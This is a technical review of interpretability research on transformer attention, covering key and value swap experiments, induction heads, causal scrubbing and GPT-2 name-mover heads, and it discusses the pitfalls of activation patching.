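Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested a version of the lookup claim that compares attention to human memory. They swapped keys, values or both between factual prompts in Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 13B, Qwen2.5 14B, Phi-4 and GPT-NeoX 20B. (They list these seven models but give the total as six.) If this version of the claim is right, spoiling the match should make the model fail to recall a fact, as when a person has a word on the tip of their tongue, and supplying the wrong content should make it state a wrong fact.

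Their prompts came from a dataset of factual and counterfactual examples with similar structure but different answers. They paired each factual prompt with counterfactual prompts with the same number of tokens, so that every key and value had a counterpart at the same position. They then ran the factual prompt with the counterfactual prompt's keys, values or both, and checked the first word of the answer. After the first generated token, the model went back to its own keys and values.

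| Replaced in the factual prompt | Answer |
|---|---|
| Values | Counterfactual in about 50% (OLMo 2) to 90% (Qwen2.5) of cases |
| Keys | Factual in about 30–40% of cases, with no shift to the counterfactual answer |
| Keys and values | Counterfactual in 100% of cases, in every model |

Value swaps barely increased perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, so the edit did not simply break the model's output. Dinh and colleagues conclude that values store content and keys are used to find it.

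The 100% result may follow from the arithmetic alone, even though it looks like the strongest of the three. Suppose both prompts end in the same token and the experimenter replaces the keys and values at every position in every layer. The final token starts with the same vector in both runs, so it has the same query in the first layer. Applying that query to the donor's keys and values gives exactly the donor's attention output. The rest of the layer works on each token separately, so the final token leaves the first layer with the donor's state. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the model has to give the donor's answer. This would be true even if every head averaged over all positions and performed no lookup.

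Whether this explains the result depends on which layers the paper edited. Its formula for the swap has no layer index, and the text doesn't name the layers or heads. It also doesn't report whether paired prompts ended in the same token. A perfect score in seven models would be expected if the edit covered every layer and the paired prompts usually ended in the same token. If the edit covered only one layer, the score would be much more surprising and informative.

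Dinh and colleagues did not swap queries because they considered this equivalent to swapping keys and values together. In a single layer, a query swap in one prompt gives the same combination of query, keys and values as a joint key and value swap in the other prompt. But the rest of the final token's state comes from a different prompt in each case, so the model's answers can differ.

The value result is more informative because the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. It supports the delivery premise but is weak evidence about matching, because heads that always read the same position would also deliver the donor's content when the prompts have equal length and similar structure. If the edit covered several layers, the donor's values altered the residual stream in the first edited layer, which also changed the queries and keys computed in later layers unless the experimenter restored them.

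Factual accuracy could have fallen after the key swaps because matching failed or because the swaps caused general damage. No position in these prompts held the counterfactual content while its key was being replaced, so if the heads use lookup, we would expect the right answer to be lost but could not predict which answer would replace it. Swapping in keys from an unrelated prompt would have helped distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such comparison for this experiment.

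The task also doesn't match the claim. A prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" doesn't contain the word "Paris", so the model has to supply it from knowledge stored in its weights, perhaps by writing facts about the tower into the state of a token that attention later reads. That could involve a form of lookup, but the prompt has no competing pairs, like those in "Ann has a hat, Bob has a cup", whose keys an experimenter could exchange.

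Dinh and colleagues did compare their edit with a control in a separate experiment. They chose passages from well-known books that each model could recite, and set the keys of a book's distinctive words to zero in a few selected heads. In OLMo 2 they edited all heads, and recall fell sharply, while zeroing the keys of randomly chosen words had little effect. A zero key gives a word an attention score of zero, which does not prevent attention to the word, although they treat the two as equivalent. If one token has a score of 4 and another has −3, zeroing the second token's key raises its attention weight from about 0.001 to 0.018.

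### Replacing attention weights and values separately

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, separated the two parts of attention in a different setting. Each of their prompts contains a rule and a passage, such as a rule that requires vegan cooking and a tiramisu recipe with eggs and mascarpone. In a matched prompt, the passage agrees with the rule. Across nine models, 78.2% of answers were valid when the passage restated the rule, compared with 25.7% when it conflicted with the rule.

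In four open models, the study measured the log-probability of valid answers minus that of invalid ones, at an early step of the answer where the supportive and conflicting prompts differed strongly. It then reran the conflicting prompt and rebuilt the attention output using the attention weights, the values or both from the supportive run. The table shows how far each edit, applied across the whole prompt, moved the measure towards valid answers. The last column is the interaction, calculated from the other three.

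| Model | Both | Values only | Weights only | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.367 | 0.934 (68.3%) | 0.207 (15.1%) | 0.226 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.175 | 1.472 (67.7%) | 0.265 (12.2%) | 0.438 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.322 | 0.857 (64.8%) | 0.160 (12.1%) | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.694 | 1.400 (82.6%) | 0.144 (8.5%) | 0.150 |

Values account for most of the difference between these prompts, but matching may still matter. Both prompts put a relevant passage in the same part of the text and differ mainly in what it recommends. A head that found the passage by matching could therefore have much the same attention weights in both runs, and replacing them would do little. A test of matching would need a donor prompt that puts the answer somewhere else.

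The edit itself may also have hidden some of the weights' effect. The two passages have different wording, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain how they aligned their tokens, so weights taken from one passage could be applied to the wrong words in the other. And when an edit replaces the weights on only some tokens, the new and remaining weights together may not sum to one, whereas softmax weights always do.

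Replacing values only inside the passage produced between a fifth and just under half of the effect of replacing values across the whole prompt. Tokens after the passage can attend to it over many layers before the model answers, so their own values can carry part of its content. A value swap limited to the words that stated a fact can therefore underestimate how much the model depends on values.

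The edit also modestly changed the models' output. When Jiang and colleagues let generation continue, the number of valid answers out of 219 rose from 38 to 51 in Llama-3-8B and from 56 to 68 in Qwen3-14B.

### What to compare the edit with

The donor should differ from the recipient in one known respect. In Gandikota and colleagues' image task, the two text prompts have the same length and differ only in the shape they ask about. The images contain the same four shapes in a different order, with different letters inside. Copying only the keys tests the effect of the new order, and copying only the queries tests the effect of the new question. Jiang and colleagues could not match their passages word for word, so they had two people rate 160 pairs without knowing which passage was meant to conflict. Average ratings of relevance, plausibility, specificity and useful information differed by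 at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Dinh and colleagues matched their prompts on length and general structure, which leaves more ways for a donor to differ.

A null edit, which writes each activation back unchanged, can show whether the editing code itself disturbs the model. Jiang and colleagues ran this check and reproduced all 219 outputs exactly. They also substituted random donor activations of the same size as the real ones, and these had almost no effect. This second control matters because a large enough change of any kind might shift an answer.

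Comparing the selected heads with random ones helps show whether the effect is specific to the heads being tested. Gandikota and colleagues replaced each selected head with a random one from the same layer. With the donor's keys in eight selected heads, the model gave the predicted letter in 83.1% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% for the random heads. But most random heads may be unrelated to the task, so a stricter comparison uses heads that resemble the selected ones, for instance in how strongly they attend to the same word. A null result for a selected head is ambiguous, because other heads may compensate for the change.

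The experimenter should choose heads on one set of prompts and report results on another. Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads, so some will score well by chance. Gandikota and colleagues ranked the heads on 200 pairs of runs, decided how many to keep on another 100, and reported results on 500 pairs they had not used for either choice.

Tracking an answer that no account predicts also helps. Suppose a key swap should change the answer from "hat" to "cup". The logit of "hat" minus the logit of "cup" would fall if the edit raised "cup", but also if it only lowered "hat". Comparing "cup" with "pen", an object in the prompt that no account predicts, distinguishes these cases. If "cup" and "pen" rise equally, the edit has probably just weakened the original answer. In the image task, each pair of images contains eight different letters, and the competing accounts predict five of them. Gandikota and colleagues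 counted the other three, along with every other token in the vocabulary, as misses.

### The objection from unnatural states

An edit may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce, and could then give the predicted answer through a route the model never normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports an example of this from patching a single direction within an activation instead of the whole vector.

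For example, suppose a state has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but it has no effect on later computation. The second can affect the answer but is always 0. Copying the whole "John" state $(-1,0)$ over the "Mary" state $(1,0)$ has no effect, because the second coordinate stays at 0. Copying only the component along $(1,1)$ gives $(0,-1)$. The second coordinate is no longer 0, so the answer may change, even though the model never uses that coordinate to distinguish the names.

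Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in one of GPT-2 small's MLP layers, which process each token separately. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching the misleading direction lowered the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole activation raised it by 8%. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu et al., 2024) argues that such effects can still be meaningful and disputes how often the problem arises in practice.

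Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, generalize the objection. If natural states fill a disc of radius $r$, combining one coordinate from each of two states can produce a point as far as $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. They prove that the same problem arises for most other shapes. Some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others activate "hidden pathways", parts of the network that stay inactive on natural inputs.

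This objection applies to key and value swaps because a token's key and value come from the same residual vector, so replacing only the key creates a pair that perhaps no single token could produce. Within one head, the mismatch is harmless because the head never compares a token's key with its value. After a clean key exchange, the head's output is still a weighted average of values from the prompt, much as if it had attended to the other position. The risk comes later, when the rest of the model combines this output with the outputs of other heads that still reflect the original prompt. The remedy for shared keys adds to this risk, since no ordinary text would change the keys for one head in a group but not for the others.

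In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models to test how easily an edit can work through them. The pathways were inactive on every unedited test prompt. They then used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction until patching along it gives the expected answer. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of the successful patches depended on the added pathways, except when the pathways kept every unit within its normal range. An edit that an optimiser has tuned to produce the right answer is therefore weak evidence about how the model normally produces it.

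Copying whole states did much better. In the same four models without added pathways, Liu and Chen reran successful patches while holding each later MLP unit within its range on natural prompts that led to the same answer. No successful whole-state patch depended on activity outside those ranges by more than a typical natural margin. This supports copying complete vectors from real runs, as most key and value swaps do. But Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, not the keys or values of one head. Their check also missed nearly all of the added pathways in which every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

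Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an edit moves the model from its natural states and repeating the edit in varied contexts, because an edit that looks harmless in one context can change the answer in another. But distance alone is a poor guide to whether an edit works through the model's own mechanism. In the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen found that patches that worked through an added pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than patches that worked through the model's own mechanism.

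## Induction heads: testing the match and the copy separately

### The two-step account

In the text "red 4 blue 7 red", the pattern suggests that "4" comes next. On the standard two-step account, a previous-token head in an early layer adds information about the preceding "red" to the state at "4". A later induction head computes its key at "4" from that information and its value from "4" itself, so the final "red" retrieves "4".

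Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, describe the weights behind these steps as associative memories. Let $e(a)$ be the vector for token $a$ as it enters the model, and $r(a)$ the altered form in which the previous-token head passes it on. Leaving position aside, the state at "4" is $e(\text{4}) + r(\text{red})$. An ideal matching matrix, in the role of $W_Q^\top W_K$, is

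$$M = \sum_a e(a)\, r(a)^\top.$$

If all these vectors have length one and are nearly orthogonal, as random vectors with many coordinates are, the attention score between the final "red" and the state at "4" is about 1. The term $e(\text{4})$ adds almost nothing to this score. The score with the state at "7", which contains $r(\text{blue})$, is about 0. A second matrix turns the value at "4" into a higher output score for "4".

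Bietti and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences in which certain characters, called triggers, had a fixed successor within each sequence but different successors across sequences. Two-layer models predicted those successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence and 95% when they varied. One-layer models reached around 55%. When the triggers never varied, the induction head responded only to those characters. A head can therefore match by content, but only for tokens it learned to match in training, and someone testing it with a key swap on other tokens would wrongly conclude that it doesn't match at all.

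*What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) measured what goes into the key in a 127-million-parameter language model. For induction head 5.8, 53% of the key came through one previous-token head and 35% through another. On repeated random tokens, head 5.8 gave the correct position 0.70 of its attention on average. Zeroing the two previous-token heads reduced this to 0.01.

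They then wrote the circuit by hand into a randomly initialised model. One set of directions in the residual stream encoded the current token, and another encoded the previous one. Each induction head took its query and value from the current-token directions and its key from the previous-token directions. Before any training, the four heads put 0.74 to 0.81 of their attention on the correct position, so the two steps are enough to produce the attention pattern. After training on 30 million words, the model reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 88.4 for a model trained from an ordinary random initialisation.

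In the trained model, 84–88% of the squared length of the four induction heads' queries and keys lies in the twelve slowest-rotating coordinate pairs. The fastest of these pairs turns about 0.003 radians per token, so for such heads it makes little difference over a few dozen tokens whether an experimenter moves a key before or after rotation.

Researchers have checked the mechanism less thoroughly in larger models. Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do on repeated random tokens, partly because the weights of large models with MLP layers are much harder to analyse. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found two induction heads that attend from the second "John" to the word after the first. They looked for the previous-token heads that feed these heads' keys, but left a full analysis of the weights for later work.

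This matters because the same attention pattern can arise in another way. In models that add position information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does, an earlier head can find the first "red" and copy its position to the final "red". The induction head can then attend to the next position, whatever word came before it. The key it matches would contain a position instead of "red".

### What each exchange should do

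The table applies the general swap predictions to both mechanisms. It assumes that the head in question decides the answer.

| Edit to "red 4 blue 7 red" | Key contains the preceding word | Key contains a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Exchange the earlier colour words in the text | 7 | 7 |
| Exchange the numbers in the text | 7 | 7 |
| Exchange both in the text | 4 | 4 |
| Exchange the word content of the head's keys at the two numbers | 7 | 4 |
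| Exchange the head's values at the two numbers | 7 | 7 |
| Exchange that key content and the values | 4 | 7 |

In "blue 4 red 7 red", a head could find "7" by matching on the word before it, or by locating the earlier "red" and moving one position along. Both mechanisms give the same answer for any text, so telling them apart requires editing the keys.

A key swap also has to be made at the right token. On the standard account, the head matches against the key at "4", which encodes the preceding word, "red". Swapping the head's keys at "red" and "blue" should therefore do almost nothing, although someone who thinks of "red" as the key and "4" as the value might try that first.

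Editing a colour word in the text changes the key, but it may also change the value at the following number, because the head computes that value from a state that now contains a different colour. The edit also moves the earlier "red" from four tokens before the final "red" to two. Exchanging the numbers changes keys as well as values, because the head computes the key at each number from a state that includes that number. The key at "blue" also changes, because the number before it is different.

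### Causal scrubbing: which inputs form the key

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the two-step account with a method called causal scrubbing. The experimenter hypothesises which inputs to each part of the model matter, then replaces all the others with inputs from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should predict the next token as well as before.

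They studied a two-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. The model adds position information to queries and keys but never to the residual stream, so an earlier head cannot copy position in the way described above. They used attention patterns to identify heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads and head 0.0 as a previous-token head. They measured performance only after tokens for which induction usually predicts the next token better than simple two-token statistics do.

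The model's average loss on this set was 0.160. When the two induction heads ran on an unrelated text while everything else ran on the original, the loss rose to 0.213. The difference of 0.053 is the induction heads' contribution. A hypothesis scores 100% if the loss stays at 0.160 after scrubbing and 0% if it rises to 0.213.

The first hypothesis followed the standard account closely. The query and the value at a token could draw only on that token's own embedding, the vector that represents it before any layer runs. The key could draw only on what the previous-token head reads from the preceding token. The researchers tested each restriction separately, then all three together.

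| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1. Add the other first-layer heads' usual reading of the same token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3. Run the previous-token head and three others on the real text | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. As 2, but treat those three others as reading only the current token, for queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
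| 5. As 4, with a rule for when the previous-token head looks elsewhere | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

In every row, the joint score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores, as it would be if each restriction weakened the heads independently. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. The low joint score therefore doesn't mean that one part of the account is badly wrong.

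The first refinement accounts for most of what was missing from the value. Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so add a transformed copy of its embedding to the state. The induction heads appear to use these copies as well as the original embedding. The second refinement allows longer matches. If "the red 4" appears earlier in the text and the latest tokens are "the red", two tokens match instead of one.

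The third refinement has the highest joint score, partly because it is less specific. It leaves four first-layer heads running normally, with no description of what they do. Three of them often attend to every copy of the current word. Since first-layer values contain only the word, reading another copy gives the same result as reading the current token. The fourth refinement includes this equivalence explicitly and still recovers 86%. The fifth covers cases where the previous-token head attends elsewhere, such as after "a" or "an" and after some quotation marks.

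*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023), also from Redwood, repeated the test on a model of the same design with a stricter measure. The 2022 scores compare average losses, so a scrub's improvements on some tokens can offset its damage on others. The 2023 paper used the absolute change in loss at each token and included all tokens. By this measure, the standard account explained 48.7% of the effect for the query, 53.3% for the key, 64.1% for the value and 28.2% for all three together.

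Including what the other first-layer heads read from the relevant token raised the figure to 86.2% for the value and 72.6% for the query. For the key it rose only to 55.8%, even though every first-layer head could now contribute information about the preceding token. The researchers concluded that the key also uses tokens further back.

Attention patterns in larger models suggest the same. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that heads attend to a key more than twice as strongly when the two tokens before it match the current text as when only one does, and still more strongly when three match. The study didn't ablate any heads, so it doesn't show whether the model relies on this attention. If the longer matches do have a causal role, changing only the information about the immediately preceding token would leave part of an old match in place, and attention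 might move only partly.

Both Redwood studies test which inputs the heads need, but not whether a new key redirects retrieval. The parts that are important under the hypothesis always come from the original text, so the token to retrieve never changes. In the colour example, scrubbing tests whether the model still predicts "4" when the key at "4" contains only "red", while a key swap tests whether it predicts "7" when the key at "7" contains "red". A head could do well on the first test and poorly on the second if, for example, it also used position to choose between candidates.

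### Where the pair is stored

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, asked where a model stores the link between the two tokens in a pair. They trained small models from scratch on associative recall, in which the model reads a list such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and then "C", and must answer "3". Each test list had 32 pairs. They call "C" the key and "3" the value, but these are tokens, not vectors inside a head, so "cue" and "answer" are clearer names here.

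The researchers compared transformers with several alternatives to standard attention. Most were state space models, which read a text from left to right and update a fixed-size memory instead of looking back at every earlier token. For each model, the researchers changed the cue in the list to a different token, which usually made the model fail. They then restored the original state at one token, just before the second layer, and measured how much probability the correct answer regained. The table shows the largest models of each type.

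| Architecture | Original | Cue changed | Restored at cue | Restored at answer | Restored at final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |

In the transformer, information about the cue has moved to the answer token by the end of the first layer, as the two-step account predicts. The same is true of Based, which combines a simplified form of attention with short convolutions that mix each token with a few tokens before it. In Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena, the first layer has already passed the final token the information needed to answer. Two other architectures, H3 and BaseConv, barely learned the task.

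Consistent with this, a one-layer transformer failed at the task, while a one-layer Mamba model answered 96.25% of questions correctly, slightly more than the two-layer Mamba.

Mamba contains short convolutions, and it couldn't learn the task when they were too short to include the previous token. But edits inside Mamba's layers showed that in nine of the ten models that learned the task to any useful degree, the first layer's convolution moved information about each cue to the next cue rather than to the answer. In "A 2 C 3", information about "A" ended up at "C". An experimenter who looked for the link at the answer token would find nothing, even though the model forms the link first and retrieves it afterwards.

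In transformers, the link doesn't depend on the two tokens being adjacent. Arora and colleagues generated a second set of texts from a grammar that puts a varying number of tokens between the members of a pair. Restoring the state at the answer token still recovered most of the transformer's performance. A head that only copied from one position back couldn't have formed these links, so the first step of the mechanism is broader than in the standard account.

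The restoration replaced the answer token's whole state, from which the second layer computes the token's key and value. Since the answer token had never changed, the restored information was about the cue. In the two-step account, this information works through the key, but the experiment can't rule out that it works through the value.

### Restoring the key alone

In *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) made the narrower edit, mainly in hybrid models, which place recurrent or short-range layers between ordinary attention layers. Their prompts have the form "A B … C D … A", where B is the right answer. They first disrupted how the early layers carry information about A to B's position, which lowered B's score relative to D's. Then, in the attention layer that does the retrieval, they restored only the original key at B.

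In Qwen3.5-4B, a publicly released model, the disruption reduced the logit difference by 1.44, and restoring the key recovered 1.42 of that, or 98.3%. In the smaller models trained for the study, recovery was between 98% and just over 100%, except in a 318-million-parameter hybrid, where the gains from two attention layers added up to 83.1%. Restoring the value at B, the query, or a key at another position recovered much less.

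This result is stronger evidence for matching than the Redwood or Arora results, because it shows that information about the preceding token affects the answer through the key. But it restores the right key instead of supplying a wrong one, and it applies to an attention layer rather than a single head.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the match and the copy separately. To test the match, they exchanged the cues in a second prompt, "C B … A D … A", and copied a layer's entire update at the final token from one run to the other. This edit reflects the change in which pair matches, but it also carries over everything else the layer adds at that token. To test the copy, they used what was effectively a value swap, though they didn't call it that. They replaced B and D with new tokens while holding the keys, query and attention weights fixed, and patched only what individual heads read from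 the values. Both effects were concentrated in the same attention layers.

In some prompts, the preceding token is not enough to identify the right match. In "Anna chose Oslo" and "Ben chose Rome", the same word comes before both cities, so the key at "Oslo" has to include "Anna" from two tokens back. Cheng and colleagues found that this earlier context also affects retrieval through the key.

### Copying tokens and copying whole words

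The value at "4" only has to contain one token, but many words consist of several. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b and found that these models have separate heads for copying whole words.

The token copying score is used to find ordinary token-level induction heads. The intact prompt contains a random sequence twice, with the second copy cut off before its end. The corrupted prompt replaces the first copy with other random tokens, so there is nothing to match. A head's score is the rise in the probability of the correct next token when that head's output at the last token is copied from the intact run into the corrupted one.

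The score for whole words measures a head's effect on the token after next. Suppose the sequence ends in "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The experimenters copied a head's output at the token just before the second "waxwing", then gave the model "w" and measured how much the probability of "ax" had risen. A head that had passed on only the next token, "w", would do little to raise that probability. As a check, they ran the same test with random tokens in place of words. Some heads raised the probability of the second random token, but the largest effects were at least three times smaller than with words.

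The two scores picked out mostly different heads. Across all heads they were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models.

These scores also show how well a head's attention pattern predicts what it does. Feucht and colleagues measured attention to the token due next for token copying, and to the last token of the word for word copying. They weighted attention by the size of each value, so heads that attend to a token with a near-zero value score low. In Llama-2-7b, the correlation between attention and the causal score was 0.63 for tokens and 0.44 for words, so attention accounted for about 40% and 19% of the variation between heads. The correlations were statistically significant in all four models, but Feucht and colleagues describe the plots as "quite noisy".

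Choosing heads by attention alone would therefore find many real copying heads but rank them unreliably. The causal score comes from patching a head's whole output, so it doesn't show how the head found the right token.

Ablation supported the distinction between token-copying and word-copying heads. Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words followed by a partly completed second list, such as translations or exact copies. In Llama-2-7b, removing the top token-copying heads stopped the model from copying nonsense but left translation intact. Removing the top word-copying heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not exact copying. The results for Pythia-6.9b were less clear. With 32 token-copying heads removed, models asked to repeat a text often paraphrased it. For example, Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

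Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of word-copying heads between translation prompts to find out what these heads pass on. One prompt was for translating a Spanish word into Italian, and the other was for translating a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. When they copied the outputs of the top 80 heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt for "child" into the Japanese–Chinese prompt, Llama-2-7b produced the Chinese word for "child". The heads had passed on the word's meaning without its language or spelling. A head's output is a mixture of values, so those values must hold the meaning in a form that later layers can turn into a word in either language.

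Token-copying heads attend to the first token of the word they are about to copy, while word-copying heads tend to attend to the last. Swapping values only at the first token would therefore leave the word-copying heads copying the old word, and the model might still answer correctly. Single-token words leave no position to choose, but both kinds of head may still contribute to the answer.

### The experiment that is missing

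No published study appears to make separate key, value and joint swaps at a single named induction head in a pretrained language model. In the closest work, Huang and colleagues made all three swaps in Qwen2.5, but to every head in a layer at once. Cheng and colleagues isolated the key in Qwen3.5-4B, but they only restored it, and only for a whole layer.

*Copying Before Suppression* reports a value swap on a fixed set of heads in Pythia models early in training, when the models tend to choose the repeated name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. The swap replaced the values at the first "John" with values from a prompt that had "Mary" in that position. This raised the score of "Mary", relative to the higher of the scores for "John" and an unrelated name, by 0.21 to 0.97 across four models, so the heads' output follows the name in the value. However, the study selected the heads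 because they harmed the models' answers rather than because they met the definition of an induction head, and it did not swap their keys.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run on "red 4 blue 7 red". It would swap the keys at the two numbers before rotation, then the values, then both, at one head that earlier tests had identified. The words before each colour should be the same, so that longer matches don't favour one pair. The main measure should be the head's own contribution to the scores of "4" and "7", because the other induction heads would still read the original keys and values. The model that Fittschen and colleagues studied has four induction heads, so three unedited heads could easily keep the answer at "4" even if the fourth switched completely to "7".

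## Name-mover heads: changing the name that is read and the query that selects it

An induction head takes most of its key from one word and its value from the next. A name mover takes both its key and its value from the state at a single name, so changing that name in the text cannot separate their effects. Researchers have edited the query of name movers in GPT-2 small and the values of similar heads in Pythia models, but none of this work edits the keys on their own.

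### Finding the heads

Wang and colleagues found the name movers with path patching, a form of activation patching that measures a head's direct effect on a chosen target. They ran GPT-2 small on prompts like the one about Mary and John, and on donor prompts with three unrelated names in the same places. They then reran the original prompt, replacing one head's output at END with its output from the donor prompt and keeping every other attention head's output unchanged. No later head could respond to the change, so any shift in the logit difference came from the edited head's own output.

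Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 with donor outputs caused large drops in the logit difference. Across 500 prompts, the more these heads attended to a name, the more their output favoured that name (the correlation was above 0.81).

The copying score tests the weights without the attention, by applying them to the state at a name. Wang and colleagues took that state just after the first MLP layer. In a normal run, these heads read the state nine or ten layers into the model, when it may hold much more than the name. The score therefore shows what the weights do with a fairly clean copy of a name, not what the head writes in a particular sentence.

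### Why the query came first

Other heads can influence a name mover through its query, keys or values. Wang and colleagues focused on the query at END. They set the values aside because the weights already appeared to copy names, and the keys because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key probably contains little task-specific information.

Each state in GPT-2 depends only on the tokens up to that position, which makes this argument stronger. The states at "Mary" and the first "John" are identical whether the sentence continues "John gave a drink to" or "Mary gave a drink to", and so are their keys and values. The right answer is different, so a head can attend more to the right name in both cases only if its query changes. The keys still matter, because a query can favor one name over the other only if their keys differ.

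Path patching into the name movers' queries identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. These inhibition heads are active at END and give an average of 0.51 of their attention to the second "John". Replacing the outputs of all four with donor outputs on the path to those queries made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This is good evidence that the query controls the selection, but it does not show what the query matches on.

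### A token signal and a position signal

Wang and colleagues built donor prompts that independently changed the token signal (the identity of the repeated name) and the position signal (where that name first appeared). Exchanging the first two names reverses the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. Using random names in the same pattern keeps the position signal and makes the token signal irrelevant. The table shows the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", after the team copied the inhibition heads' outputs from each kind of donor.

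| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| "John" (original) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal is enough to make the model prefer "John". Reversing the token signal alone halves the logit difference. A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

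$$LD \approx 2.31\,s_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,s_{\text{tok}}.$$

Here $s_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one. The token term $s_{\text{tok}}$ is likewise 1 for the original token signal and −1 for the reversed one, and it is 0 for an unrelated name.

The position signal starts at the second "John". Some heads there attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after that name. Patching these heads' outputs from donors with an altered position signal reproduced at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the inhibition heads. Donors with different names in the same positions reproduced less than 8% of it.

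Wang and colleagues suspected that the position signal encoded the distance between the two mentions of "John". In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split an activation into a small number of features that are often easier to interpret. They removed features from layer 5 one at a time and identified three that mattered. All three responded to repeated words that had earlier stood just before or after "and".

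They then tested this idea without the autoencoder. Their donor prompts changed every name and added text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept its first mention on the same side of "and". Copying the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second mention from these donors preserved 93% of the logit difference, measured against zeroing those outputs. Donors that changed only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%.

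This limits what the name movers' keys could contain. The second name's key can record that "and" came before it, but the first name's key cannot record that "and" comes next, because the model computes that key before it reaches "and". The query might select a name by whether its key records a preceding "and", or by some other sign of order that coincides with it.

### Avoiding a name and matching a key

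With the token signal, the query contains "John", and the head attends less to positions whose keys also contain "John". "Mary" gains attention because the attention weights must sum to one. This is the opposite of an ordinary lookup, in which the query resembles the key of the item to retrieve.

Suppose "Mary" and the first "John" both have a score of 3, and all other tokens together count as much as one token with a score of 2. Each name then gets 0.42 of the attention. If the query lowers the score of "John" to 0, the weight on "Mary" rises to 0.71, although the score of "Mary" is still 3.

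In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) looked for this pattern in the attention scores. They averaged the name movers' queries and keys over prompts that shared a correct name, a repeated name or an order of names, then subtracted the overall average. This gave one vector for each property, so they could split an attention score into dot products between properties of the query and properties of the key.

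In head 10.0, only three of these interactions were clearly different from zero:

- the repeated name in the query with the repeated name in the key, which lowers attention to "John";
- the order of the names in the query with their order in the key, at both names;
- the correct name in the query with the correct name in the key, which lowers attention to "Mary".

Heads 9.6 and 9.9 have already written "Mary" at END, so the reading token carries at least part of the answer. Head 10.0 reads "Mary" into its query, but surprisingly, this makes it attend to "Mary" less. Head 10.0 relies on the order of the names to tell them apart. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 do not show this negative interaction.

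So the token signal works by avoidance. The position signal is harder to classify, though Wang and colleagues describe it the same way. With only two candidates, "avoid the second name" and "choose the first name" predict the same attention. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal, so much of the selection could be either avoidance or choice.

Exchanging the two complete keys would not show whether the query raises attention to "Mary" or lowers attention to "John", because attention would move from the position of "Mary" to that of "John" in either case. A better test would replace the name content of one key with that of an unrelated name, such as "Tom", and leave its position information unchanged.

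| Key edit | If the query seeks "Mary" | If the query avoids "John" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" becomes "Tom" | That position loses attention | Little change |
| "John" becomes "Tom" | Little change | That position gains attention |

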